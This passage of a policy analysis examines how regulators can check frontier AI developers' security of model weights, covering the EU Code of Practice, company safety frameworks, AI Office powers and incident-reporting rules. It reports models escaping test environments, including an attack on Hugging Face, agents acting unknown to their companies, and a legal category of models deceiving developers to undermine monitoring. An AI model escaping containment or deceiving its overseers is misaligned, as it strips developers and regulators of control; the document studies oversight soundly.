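| Independent security review | Frequent, by an accredited third party | Regular, as appropriate, if internal expertise is inadequate |
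| Confidential computing | Once available and practical | As appropriate |
| Review of access permissions | Regular | At least every six months |
| Secret training methods | Protected alongside the weights | No specific measures |

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, probably kept the SL3 floor, though the evidence is indirect. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an example framework for developers and noted that it had based an older version on the third draft. What appears to be that older version includes security measures "meeting at least RAND SL3". If it followed the draft closely, the drafters removed the SL3 label in the final round, between March and July 2025.

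The final Code drops the SL3 label, but its definition of outside attackers describes nearly the same people with nearly the same budget. Regulators lost a shared reference for the measures. With SL3 in the text, an official could have asked a developer to go through RAND's list and explain each gap, whereas now the developer chooses which guidance to compare itself with. The final text is arguably firmer on state attackers than the second draft, since it turns an encouragement into part of the required goal, but it no longer mentions states or a level of protection against them.

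The final text more clearly weakens the rule on independent security reviews. The second draft records companies' objections to a related rule on outside assessment of the risks from models. They argued that there were too few established assessors, that the rule could become a form of official pre-approval, and that such assessments might be unnecessary and onerous. The final text doesn't explain whether similar objections led the drafters to soften the rule on security reviews. A shortage of assessors would have been a less persuasive objection to that rule, because companies have hired outside security auditors for years. The second draft cited established security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2.

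Some companies wanted looser terms, but HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* recounts that the firm pressed the drafters to include red-teaming, procedures for reporting flaws, and "bug bounties" (rewards for people who find flaws). HackerOne sells such services, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

The second draft of the Code proposed measuring the share of copies of unreleased model weights that had the required protections, with a target of 100 per cent. The third draft dropped all such numerical indicators and strengthened the reporting duties instead. A percentage would have been easy to compare between companies, but it would have been only as reliable as each developer's own list of copies.

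### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but it made the same security commitments as the others because the other chapters cover transparency and copyright.

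Fewer companies have made meaningful promises about securing their model weights than have signed the Code, because the security commitments matter only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk. Signatories also include firms such as ServiceNow and the Italian telecoms operator Fastweb, which are better known for other business.

Meta is the most prominent American company to refuse to sign. It announced its decision before the first signatures became public, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were also missing from the Commission's list in September 2026. Some of these companies publish the weights of many of their models. Commitment 6 would not have required them to protect those weights after release, but it would have covered any leading model whose weights they did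 not release.

A developer that refuses to sign the Code still has the duty in Article 55. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says it must "demonstrate compliance through other means". It doesn't have to write a Security Goal or follow Appendix 4, but without a method the Commission has already endorsed, it has to persuade the AI Office that its protection is adequate. It would probably need to supply much the same evidence as a signatory, starting with which attackers it has prepared for and why its defences should stop them. The AI Office may have to ask for that evidence, since a developer outside the Code hasn't promised to send a Model Report.

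## Which security statements in published frameworks can be checked?

Under all three regimes, an official starts from what a developer has written about itself. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies, including their information security measures. Some security statements in such policies are specific enough for an official to catch a company that isn't following them, but others are so vague that hardly any evidence could contradict them.

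### Five things that make a statement checkable

A security statement is easier to check if it contains:

- a named control, so that an inspector knows what to look for;
- a named attacker, so that a tester knows whose skills and budget to imitate;
- a date or trigger, so that everyone knows when the promise starts to apply;
- a measurable condition, so that two people with the same evidence would reach the same answer;
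- someone who could observe a failure, such as the public, an employee or an assessor with access to the company's systems.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model by six weeks to improve safety and security. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This condition includes a date, but only Anthropic can say whether it is satisfied with its progress.

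Anthropic has set itself a firmer target on another subject, testing its models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method for getting round those safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the method had to match everything that participants in the company's bug bounty could collectively find. Anthropic declared the goal met on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. Outsiders can argue about whether that comparison was fair, whereas the word "satisfied" gives them nothing specific to dispute.

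That goal concerns misuse by customers, but a developer could write a similar one for theft. The developer might promise that by a given date no single employee will be able to copy a full set of model weights, and then test the promise by hiring people to try to copy one.

The five conditions test only whether someone could find out that a statement was false, not whether the defence it describes is good. For example, a promise to change every password in January would easily meet all five but protect very little.

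### What the developers promise

Claims that a control exists tend to be the easiest to check. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic plans to keep "logs for all critical AI-development activities". It would use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. An assessor could pick a critical activity and ask to see its log.

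Anthropic's most detailed public list of security controls describes measures it was planning in October 2024. The list is still on its policy web page (Anthropic, 2026). It includes approval by several people before anyone gets access to the model weights, fake weights as bait for intruders, and regular sweeps of its offices for surveillance devices. An inspector could check nearly every item, but Anthropic called them "non-binding descriptions" of its plans.

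In Anthropic's newest claims, reported by Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. An assessor could verify both claims, but the count means little unless the assessor also knows how serious the issues were and how many remain. A high number could reflect a thorough search, a poor starting point, or both.

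Claims that the defences work are often much vaguer. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation. An assessor could check that this happened, but would have to judge whether the risks were small enough, because the promise includes no measure of this.

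xAI (2026) opens its framework of June 2026 by describing its mission as building AI with "rigorous safety and security at every stage of development". It would be unfair to judge a whole framework by its introduction, where companies tend to speak in general terms. But an official who treated this sentence as a security claim would have nothing to test.

A company can also indicate which attackers it defends against by adopting a security level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties protections to the capabilities a model has reached. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the "heightened Security Level 2+ standard" that the April 2026 version introduced. The label appears to add something to RAND's SL2, which covers professional attackers looking for an easy target. If so, an assessor could compare the company's defences with RAND's measures,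 but would need a separate definition of the "plus".

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is more specific about when protections start. Meta promises to apply a set list of measures if it finds that a model has reached its critical risk threshold and that the risk "cannot be mitigated". The weakness is that Meta itself decides whether both conditions are met.

None of these statements is a claim that no breach has occurred. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that a better version of the current text would share the company's record of security incidents and specify which attackers OpenAI did and did not plan to withstand. It noted that OpenAI had declined to share incidents in the past. Amodei came closer to denying a breach in November, when he said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. His statement was about the reason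 for the delay and did not rule out a theft.

The table applies the test to eight statements. "Assessor" means an outsider with access to the company's records and systems.

| Statement | Kind of claim | Control | Attacker | Date or trigger | Measure | Who could find it false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, 2025: "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" | Stops named attackers | No | Yes | Yes | No | Assessor, in part |
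| Anthropic: "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Control works | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Assessor with records from 2025 |
| Anthropic: "logs for all critical AI-development activities" | Control exists | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Assessor |
| Anthropic: a Risk Report every three to six months, covering security measures | Control exists | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Public |
| OpenAI: no deployment until risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Control works | No | No | Yes | No | Nobody, beyond the procedure |
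| Google DeepMind's framework: "Security Level 2+" | Stops named attackers | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Assessor |
| Meta: set measures if a critical risk "cannot be mitigated" | Control exists | Yes | No | Yes | No | Assessor, once Meta declares the threshold reached |
| xAI: "rigorous safety and security at every stage" | Control works | No | No | No | No | Nobody |

The public can check only one of these promises, the promise to publish regular reports. Readers can tell whether a report is late, but not whether it describes the company's security accurately. An assessor would need inside access to check most of the other promises.

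### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is an example of how a fairly checkable promise can change over time. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to introduce stricter safeguards, including against the theft of weights, if a model passed certain capability levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, adds that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Missing its own standard could therefore have been expensive for Anthropic well before any law penalised it.

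In Version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic replaced the security standard's detailed lists of safeguards with a description of the result they should achieve, so that it could adapt the safeguards as it learned more. It also clarified which attackers the standard covered: criminals, corporate spies, employees and states using untargeted methods. The standard therefore did not cover state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic, or "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees secretly working for a government or under its pressure.

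On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened that last exclusion. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the standard no longer covered any sophisticated insider or any insider compromised by a state. Later that month the company applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing before any model required the standard, because it expected that one soon might.

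Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. ASL-3 addressed two dangers. The first was that a model would help people make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal "jailbreak" (a trick that defeats the safeguards on every request) was more likely to cause this than theft. Anthropic thought the few employees who could steal the model did not change the risk much. The second danger was that a model able to do AI research would sabotage the company from within, which generally didn't require anyone to steal the model.

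The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks. A single employee who stole and published the weights would give many people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not withdraw it the way it can fix a jailbreak. Anthropic could reply that few employees would do this, and it may be right, but that is a reason to think the risk is small, and the same could be said of many attackers the standard still covered.

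The change also made it harder to show that Anthropic had failed the standard. Anthropic described the excluded people as the small number of employees who might be able to steal a model. If one of them had stolen one, the company would have suffered a serious breach without failing its standard. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so a developer could have met ASL-3 and still fallen short of SL3. A signatory of the EU Code would find it hard to justify the same exclusion, because its Security Goal must cover insiders and the Code makes no exception for skilled ones.

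Even so, the 2025 standard did well on parts of the test because it named attackers, had a trigger, and took effect with a particular model. It failed on measurement because its wording was loose. An assessor would have had good grounds for calling the claim false after finding that an ordinary criminal gang could easily get in, but not after finding a route that was difficult but possible.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now promises to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". Version 3.4 describes some of Anthropic's safeguards against misuse in detail, but for security it refers only to "a number of noteworthy security controls" and links to the 2025 announcement. It does not list which attackers are in or out of scope. Anthropic says the specifics may change as long as the measures remain at least as robust. An assessor who knew exactly what was in place in May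 2025 could check whether they have, but the public has never had the full baseline.

Anthropic's new policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for more dangerous models. Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone, because the world might be less safe if a careful developer paused while others carried on. This argument applies better to pausing than to security, since a developer can protect its own weights whatever its rivals do. However, SL4 would presumably slow a developer's researchers down, and a company that fell behind would lose some of the influence Anthropic wants to keep.

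The rewrite also made some things easier to check. Each Risk Report must describe the security measures in place on a given date and discuss how effective they are. Anthropic must then stick to that description or report noteworthy changes, and it must disclose where it has redacted the public version. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, so an engineer who notices a false description of the access controls can flag it.

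External checks are more limited. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a report only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that oversees the company) asks for one, or if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Reviewers must have experience testing models for dangerous capabilities. The selection criteria don't mention computer security, though Anthropic may divide a report between reviewers with different expertise. A separate external review about once a year covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

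The commentator Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that flexibility is the new policy's fundamental design principle, and that the change broke promises many people had relied on. Anthropic describes the goals in its new roadmap as "not hard commitments". For a regulator, the loss of the attacker list probably matters most, because it was the part of the old standard that specified what a tester should try.

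### How outsiders rate the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, concluded in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that company frameworks have "weak teeth". It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides. Those gaps closely match two parts of the test, the measurable condition and the outside observer.

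The institute credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework that included commitments to third-party audits, but urged it to reverse changes it had made in version 3.0. The credit is fair for process, but because Anthropic's outside reviews are limited, a regulator shouldn't treat that credit as an endorsement of the company's security. Grades for published frameworks measure what companies promise, so a company could score well for precise commitments and then ignore them, while a well-defended company that publishes little would score badly.

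### Does liability make frameworks vaguer?

Because a company is liable for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer would advise it to make its promises vaguer or narrower, or to move them to a document the law doesn't cover.

Companies have begun to publish legal compliance frameworks separately from their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that covers how the company protects model weights, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said its new governance framework explained how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework also included practices that go beyond those requirements. Judging by its contents page, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has about two pages on security.

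Anthropic says it keeps its compliance framework separate from its main policy because the statutes define "catastrophic risk" differently, and because adding every legal duty would make the policy less focused. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticised OpenAI over the Midas Project's allegation, disagreed. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he accused Anthropic of being the first company to create a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments".

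A company gets only partial protection by moving a promise from its legal framework to a voluntary policy. California's ban on misleading statements applies wherever a developer makes them, so Anthropic could still be liable if it falsely claimed in its voluntary policy to be keeping logs. But if it only abandoned a plan to keep logs, the state might have to show that the voluntary policy was part of the legal framework. Anthropic leaves open whether it is, writing that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements".

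The evidence that liability makes the wording vaguer is weaker. Anthropic removed its detailed lists of safeguards more than a year before SB 53 took effect, and excluded sophisticated insiders more than seven months before. Its own commitment not to deploy without the safeguards was reason enough to avoid a standard it might not meet. The timing of the February 2026 rewrite fits better, since it came less than eight weeks after the law took effect. But Anthropic's stated reason was competition between developers, and the rewrite added reporting duties that create new ways for it to be caught breaking its commitments.

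xAI's wording was already cautious before the law. In August 2025 xAI (2025) described the thresholds, metrics and procedures it "may utilize", which committed it to very little. That December, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a version that declared itself compliant with the Act and had the statute's term, frontier AI framework, in its title. Google DeepMind moved the other way. It introduced its higher security standard in April 2026, when the California law was already in force, although the review of that version still found limited external accountability.

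OpenAI's next revision of its Preparedness Framework will be another test. The company said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and signs that its Astra model might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity as reasons to strengthen its safeguards. An attack like that pushes a company to make more security promises, but the California lawsuit that followed gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to limit them.

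Penalties probably don't explain much of this, since fines seem too small and broken security promises too hard to discover. Lawsuits, court orders and bad publicity are more plausible deterrents. They are also a greater risk for a developer that keeps good records, because those records would prove a violation.

### What could push the other way

Companies may gain from being specific if it makes people trust them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top". He says he asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and accepts that competition can also lower standards.

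This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is believable for practices that outsiders can see. They can't see most security controls. A recruit can compare two companies' published reports but not their access logs, so companies competing for trust may gain as much from a confident description as from a good defence. Anthropic's policy commits it to making "a significant effort" to match a rival's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the rival has adopted a significantly better one at a comparable cost. It would usually have trouble getting that evidence about how rivals protect their model weights.

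The duty to justify changes, which California and New York both impose, could also discourage companies from quietly weakening a promise. Anthropic's changelog, for example, explained why the company had excluded sophisticated insiders, so outsiders could see the change and dispute the reasoning. But having to explain a change doesn't prevent it, and the legal duty covers only the statutory framework. A company that keeps its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document can revise them without giving the state a reason.

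A rule setting minimum content would deal with the incentive more directly, since a company can't gain by leaving out what every company must include. A regulator could require each published framework to state which attackers the defences should stop, the point at which each protection starts, and who outside the security team checks it. The controls and test results could go in a confidential version. New York's new office may be able to require this through its power over reporting and publication. The EU Code already requires signatories to name the attackers they aim to stop, but doesn't expressly require them to do so publicly.

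## What can the EU AI Office do to check a provider's security?

A signatory of the Code sends the AI Office its own account of how it protects a model. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has also been able to demand evidence from any provider (the AI Act's term for a company that puts a model on the EU market). Most of these powers formally belong to the European Commission, which uses them through the AI Office.

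Before that date, the Office relied on cooperation. According to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed only in June, after months of requests, to let the EU use its Mythos model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory" (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

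The Office still prefers to start with technical discussions with providers. In its guidance on the new powers, the European Commission calls these discussions "a first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

### Demanding documents and answers

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, including the cybersecurity duty in Article 55. The Office could therefore ask where a developer stores its weights, who opened them in a given week, or what happened in its last simulated attack. The provider must supply the information and is responsible for any errors, even if its lawyers write the answer.

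Article 91 is less clear about whether the Office can demand evidence that doesn't exist yet. A provider that has never tested its defences against a dishonest engineer could say so and argue that an order to run such a test goes beyond a request for information.

The Office also needs to know what to ask for. A scientific panel of independent experts can help, because the Commission may request information that the panel needs for its work. The Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. An engineer's tip about which log to request could be more useful than a long general questionnaire.

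### Evaluating a model

If the provider's answers are insufficient to assess compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after the scientific panel issues a "qualified alert" under Article 90, which is a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert could therefore let the Office start an evaluation without a long exchange of letters first.

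Article 92 mentions access through APIs (interfaces that let other software use a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), are much more specific. They let the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

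Employee-level access could be very useful for checking security. An evaluator with an engineer's account could try to copy the weights and see whether anything stopped the transfer, which is the kind of test needed to check a claim about insiders. Article 92 allows evaluations to assess compliance with the Act, and the Act requires adequate cybersecurity, so the Office would have a good reply if a provider objected that this evaluates the company rather than the model.

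The rules also let the Commission make a provider switch off any logging that could track the evaluators, presumably so that the provider can't learn what they are testing. The Commission can demand this only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. However, companies use the same kind of logs to detect intruders, and an unlogged account with an engineer's permissions would be very useful to a spy. In a security test, the Commission would probably want to leave the logs on, partly to check whether the provider can detect an intruder.

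The Commission can appoint outside experts to do these checks. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. It must also assess how well they protect information. Recent work for a provider doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible because few people know how these companies' systems work.

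### Networks, buildings and staff

Someone trying to steal a model's weights might start by hacking an employee's email account, paying a bribe or entering through a badly guarded door. An evaluator could test the model for months without learning whether any of these would work.

The procedural rules clearly cover the servers that host the model. They probably cover the login systems employees use to access it, because the AI Office's access can match that of employees. It is less certain that they cover the rest of the company's network, even though an attacker may well start there.

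Neither Article 92 nor the procedural rules mention entering buildings or interviewing staff. A provider could argue that legislators left these powers out on purpose, and a July 2026 change to the Act supports that argument. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, added Article 75a, which lets officials enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*).

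However, those powers cover AI systems, the products, such as chatbots, that companies build around models. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises a system if the same company or group made both the system and its underlying model, or if the system is part of one of the largest online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include systems for law enforcement, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

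| Power | Over models | Over AI systems the Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes, and the provider must answer | Yes, but a "simple request" is voluntary |
| Get technical access | Yes, possibly including weights and hosting infrastructure | Yes, with explanations |
| Enter premises | No express power | Yes, within the EU |
| Question staff in person | No express power | Yes, during an inspection |
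| Order a company to keep records | No express power | Yes |

Legislators gave the Office powers to inspect AI systems but included none in the chapter on models. A court would therefore probably decide that the Office can't enter a data centre to check how a provider protects its model weights unless the provider agrees. The Office also has no power to make a provider preserve records. This could matter nearly as much, because a company may routinely delete access logs before the Office asks for them.

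The Office might try to check a model's security by inspecting a product built on it. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so an inspection concerning ChatGPT could take officials into the company's European offices. Article 75a allows the Office to use what it finds there "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which seems broad enough to include the duties on models. But the Office must state the subject of an inspection in advance, and the duty to secure a model doesn't apply to chatbots, so the company would have grounds to complain if officials looked for the model's weights. Article 75a also applies only within the EU, and American developers presumably keep many of their weights in the United States.

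The Office can at least ask to visit a provider's data centre. Before requesting access to a model, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal safeguards, and the provider is free to include a tour. A provider with good physical security might welcome a visit, but one that wanted to hide weaknesses could decline.

### Ordering a provider to improve

If the Office finds poor security, Article 93 lets the Commission request changes. But the article's paragraph on making a provider comply with its duties omits Article 55, which contains the cybersecurity duty. It refers to Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU.

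The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk. So if a provider's written answers showed that any engineer could copy the weights, the Office would apparently have to evaluate the model before the Commission could use this power to require a fix. The Commission could also threaten a fine for breaking Article 55, which might achieve the same result sooner.

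The Commission may also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The threat of these measures would put pressure on a company to improve its security, but withdrawing a model from European customers would leave its weights on the same servers, just as exposed to theft.

A negotiated fix may work better. If a provider offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. A binding promise to move the weights to a more restricted network by a fixed date would be much easier to check than the Act's requirement of "adequate" protection.

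Under the procedural rules, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, without waiting for formal proceedings. To do so, it must have initial evidence of an infringement and see an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or the public interest.

### Fines

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* estimates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. California's maximum is much lower, at $1 million per violation.

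The same ceiling applies to a provider that ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a requested measure. Lawfare gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit. Mondaq gives those figures for misleading answers about AI systems, so Lawfare may have confused the rules for AI systems with Article 101.

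To fine a provider, the Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. When it sets the amount, the Commission has to take account of commitments the provider made under the Code, which gives providers another reason to sign. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

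A provider could find it easier to contest a charge of inadequate security than a charge of refusing to answer, because experts can disagree about what "adequate" means for a given model, whereas a missed deadline is documented.

### Keeping the answers secret

The answers that most help the AI Office check a provider's security would also be the most useful to a thief. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, ask only for data they strictly need, and protect that data with adequate cybersecurity. The procedural rules extend these duties to outside experts.

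The same rules normally require companies to send documents digitally, and allow paper only where digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult. A provider therefore has no clear right to insist on showing officials a network diagram in a secure room instead of sending a copy. If several developers answer fully, the Commission will hold descriptions of all their defences.

A company that helps with a case against someone else also risks having its documents disclosed. If a cloud supplier gives the Commission documents about a developer's servers and the case goes ahead, outside lawyers and technical experts working for the developer can normally read them without redactions, but must not pass them on. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the developer's need to see it.

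### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but that must be too late, because journalists reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

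Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Many of these requests did not concern security. In October Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had been asked about safety and security, and about 20 about copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission had not previously named any recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

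The text of the questions isn't public, but Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also wanted to check that they had good cybersecurity and protected the physical infrastructure. Mondaq describes the focus as "physical, human and AI-related risks". Other questions covered the access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' security recommendations, and how they monitor models already on the market.

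These are the right subjects. The questions about physical and human threats are especially useful because the Office has no express power to inspect those areas itself.

Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which is puzzling because Article 91 has no such category and requires providers of models to answer. Under the rules on AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple request", but it can be fined if it answers and misleads the Office.

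Euractiv describes an intermediate approach, in which a provider that doesn't answer gets a second request and faces a fine if it ignores that one too. The Commission may have borrowed this from EU competition law, where it can send a simple request before adopting a binding decision. Ignoring the first request would be risky under the wording of Article 91, but the provider could argue that it wasn't negligent because the title led it to think answering was voluntary.

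Refusal hasn't been an issue so far, because the companies replied. On 9 November, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the AI Office was analysing their answers. The previous Friday, the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments, including the attack on Hugging Face. It asked how many incidents had happened, which ones took place in Europe and which models were involved.

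Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. The Commission could open an investigation next, but as of early December it doesn't appear to have announced one or published any conclusions about the answers.

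### Does the Act cover internal testing?

The November questions may go beyond what the Act covers, because the incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it would be a stretch to treat an agent as having been "put into service" because it escaped. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises both positions and says the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

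The Act's text strongly supports Scannell. It applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models, in the wording reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) notes that the preamble also excludes models that a company uses before launch solely for research, development and prototyping.

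The Commission has some support too. The same passage of the preamble adds that a provider must comply once the model reaches the market. At least one duty under the Act applies earlier, because a provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. So the Act partly covers development, although a duty to notify is much narrower than a duty to keep every experiment under control.

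The Office may be able to avoid the dispute when it asks about security. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in the EU, and they probably use many of the same staff and systems to protect released and unreleased weights. The Office can ask about those defences because they protect a model on the market, and it would also learn a good deal about how the unreleased weights are protected.

The AI Office would have more trouble punishing a company for the theft of an unreleased model. The official's argument depends on an effect on the EU market, which was easy to see when Hugging Face was attacked. If a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model and kept it for its own use, there might be no such effect. Signatories of the Code have also promised to protect their models during development, but breaking the Code isn't in itself illegal.

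### What a written answer can establish

A written answer records what a company claims on a known date, and the company risks a fine if it misleads the Office. Published frameworks usually provide less than this. The Office can compare the answer with the company's Model Report, a whistleblower's account, or other developers' replies to the same question. If nine companies explain how they stop an administrator from switching off the alarms and a tenth doesn't mention it, the Office can investigate that omission next.

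Written answers are most useful when the Office asks for records instead of descriptions. A provider can answer "Do you review who has access to the weights?" with a confident assurance. If the Office asks for the list of people with access on two dates of its choosing, and for the records of every review in between, the provider has to produce them or admit that they don't exist. Such records can show fairly well that a control exists and that staff use it.

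Such records can't establish that the control would stop a thief, and the company's answer will leave out any copy of the weights it has forgotten. Virkkunen's remark about companies that don't know what their agents are doing also applies to theft, which a company may not notice. If a provider took reasonable care but failed to notice an intruder, the Commission couldn't fine it for reporting no breach.

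To find out whether the defences work, the Office can request the full report of any simulated attack the provider has already run, including the attempts that succeeded. If there is no such report, or if the testers never tried to steal the model's weights, the Office would have to run its own test under Article 92.

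## When must a breach be reported, and who sees the report?

A breach is strong evidence against a security claim. If a developer claims that criminals can't copy its model weights and a criminal gang then does, a regulator can doubt the claim without inspecting anything. But the regulator has to hear about the breach, and the company has good reasons to keep quiet. California, New York and the EU Code all make developers report some incidents confidentially. However, the two American laws do not appear to require a report if a foreign government copies a leading model's weights and nobody gets hurt.

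### What counts as an incident

California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that Illinois uses it too. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
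- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

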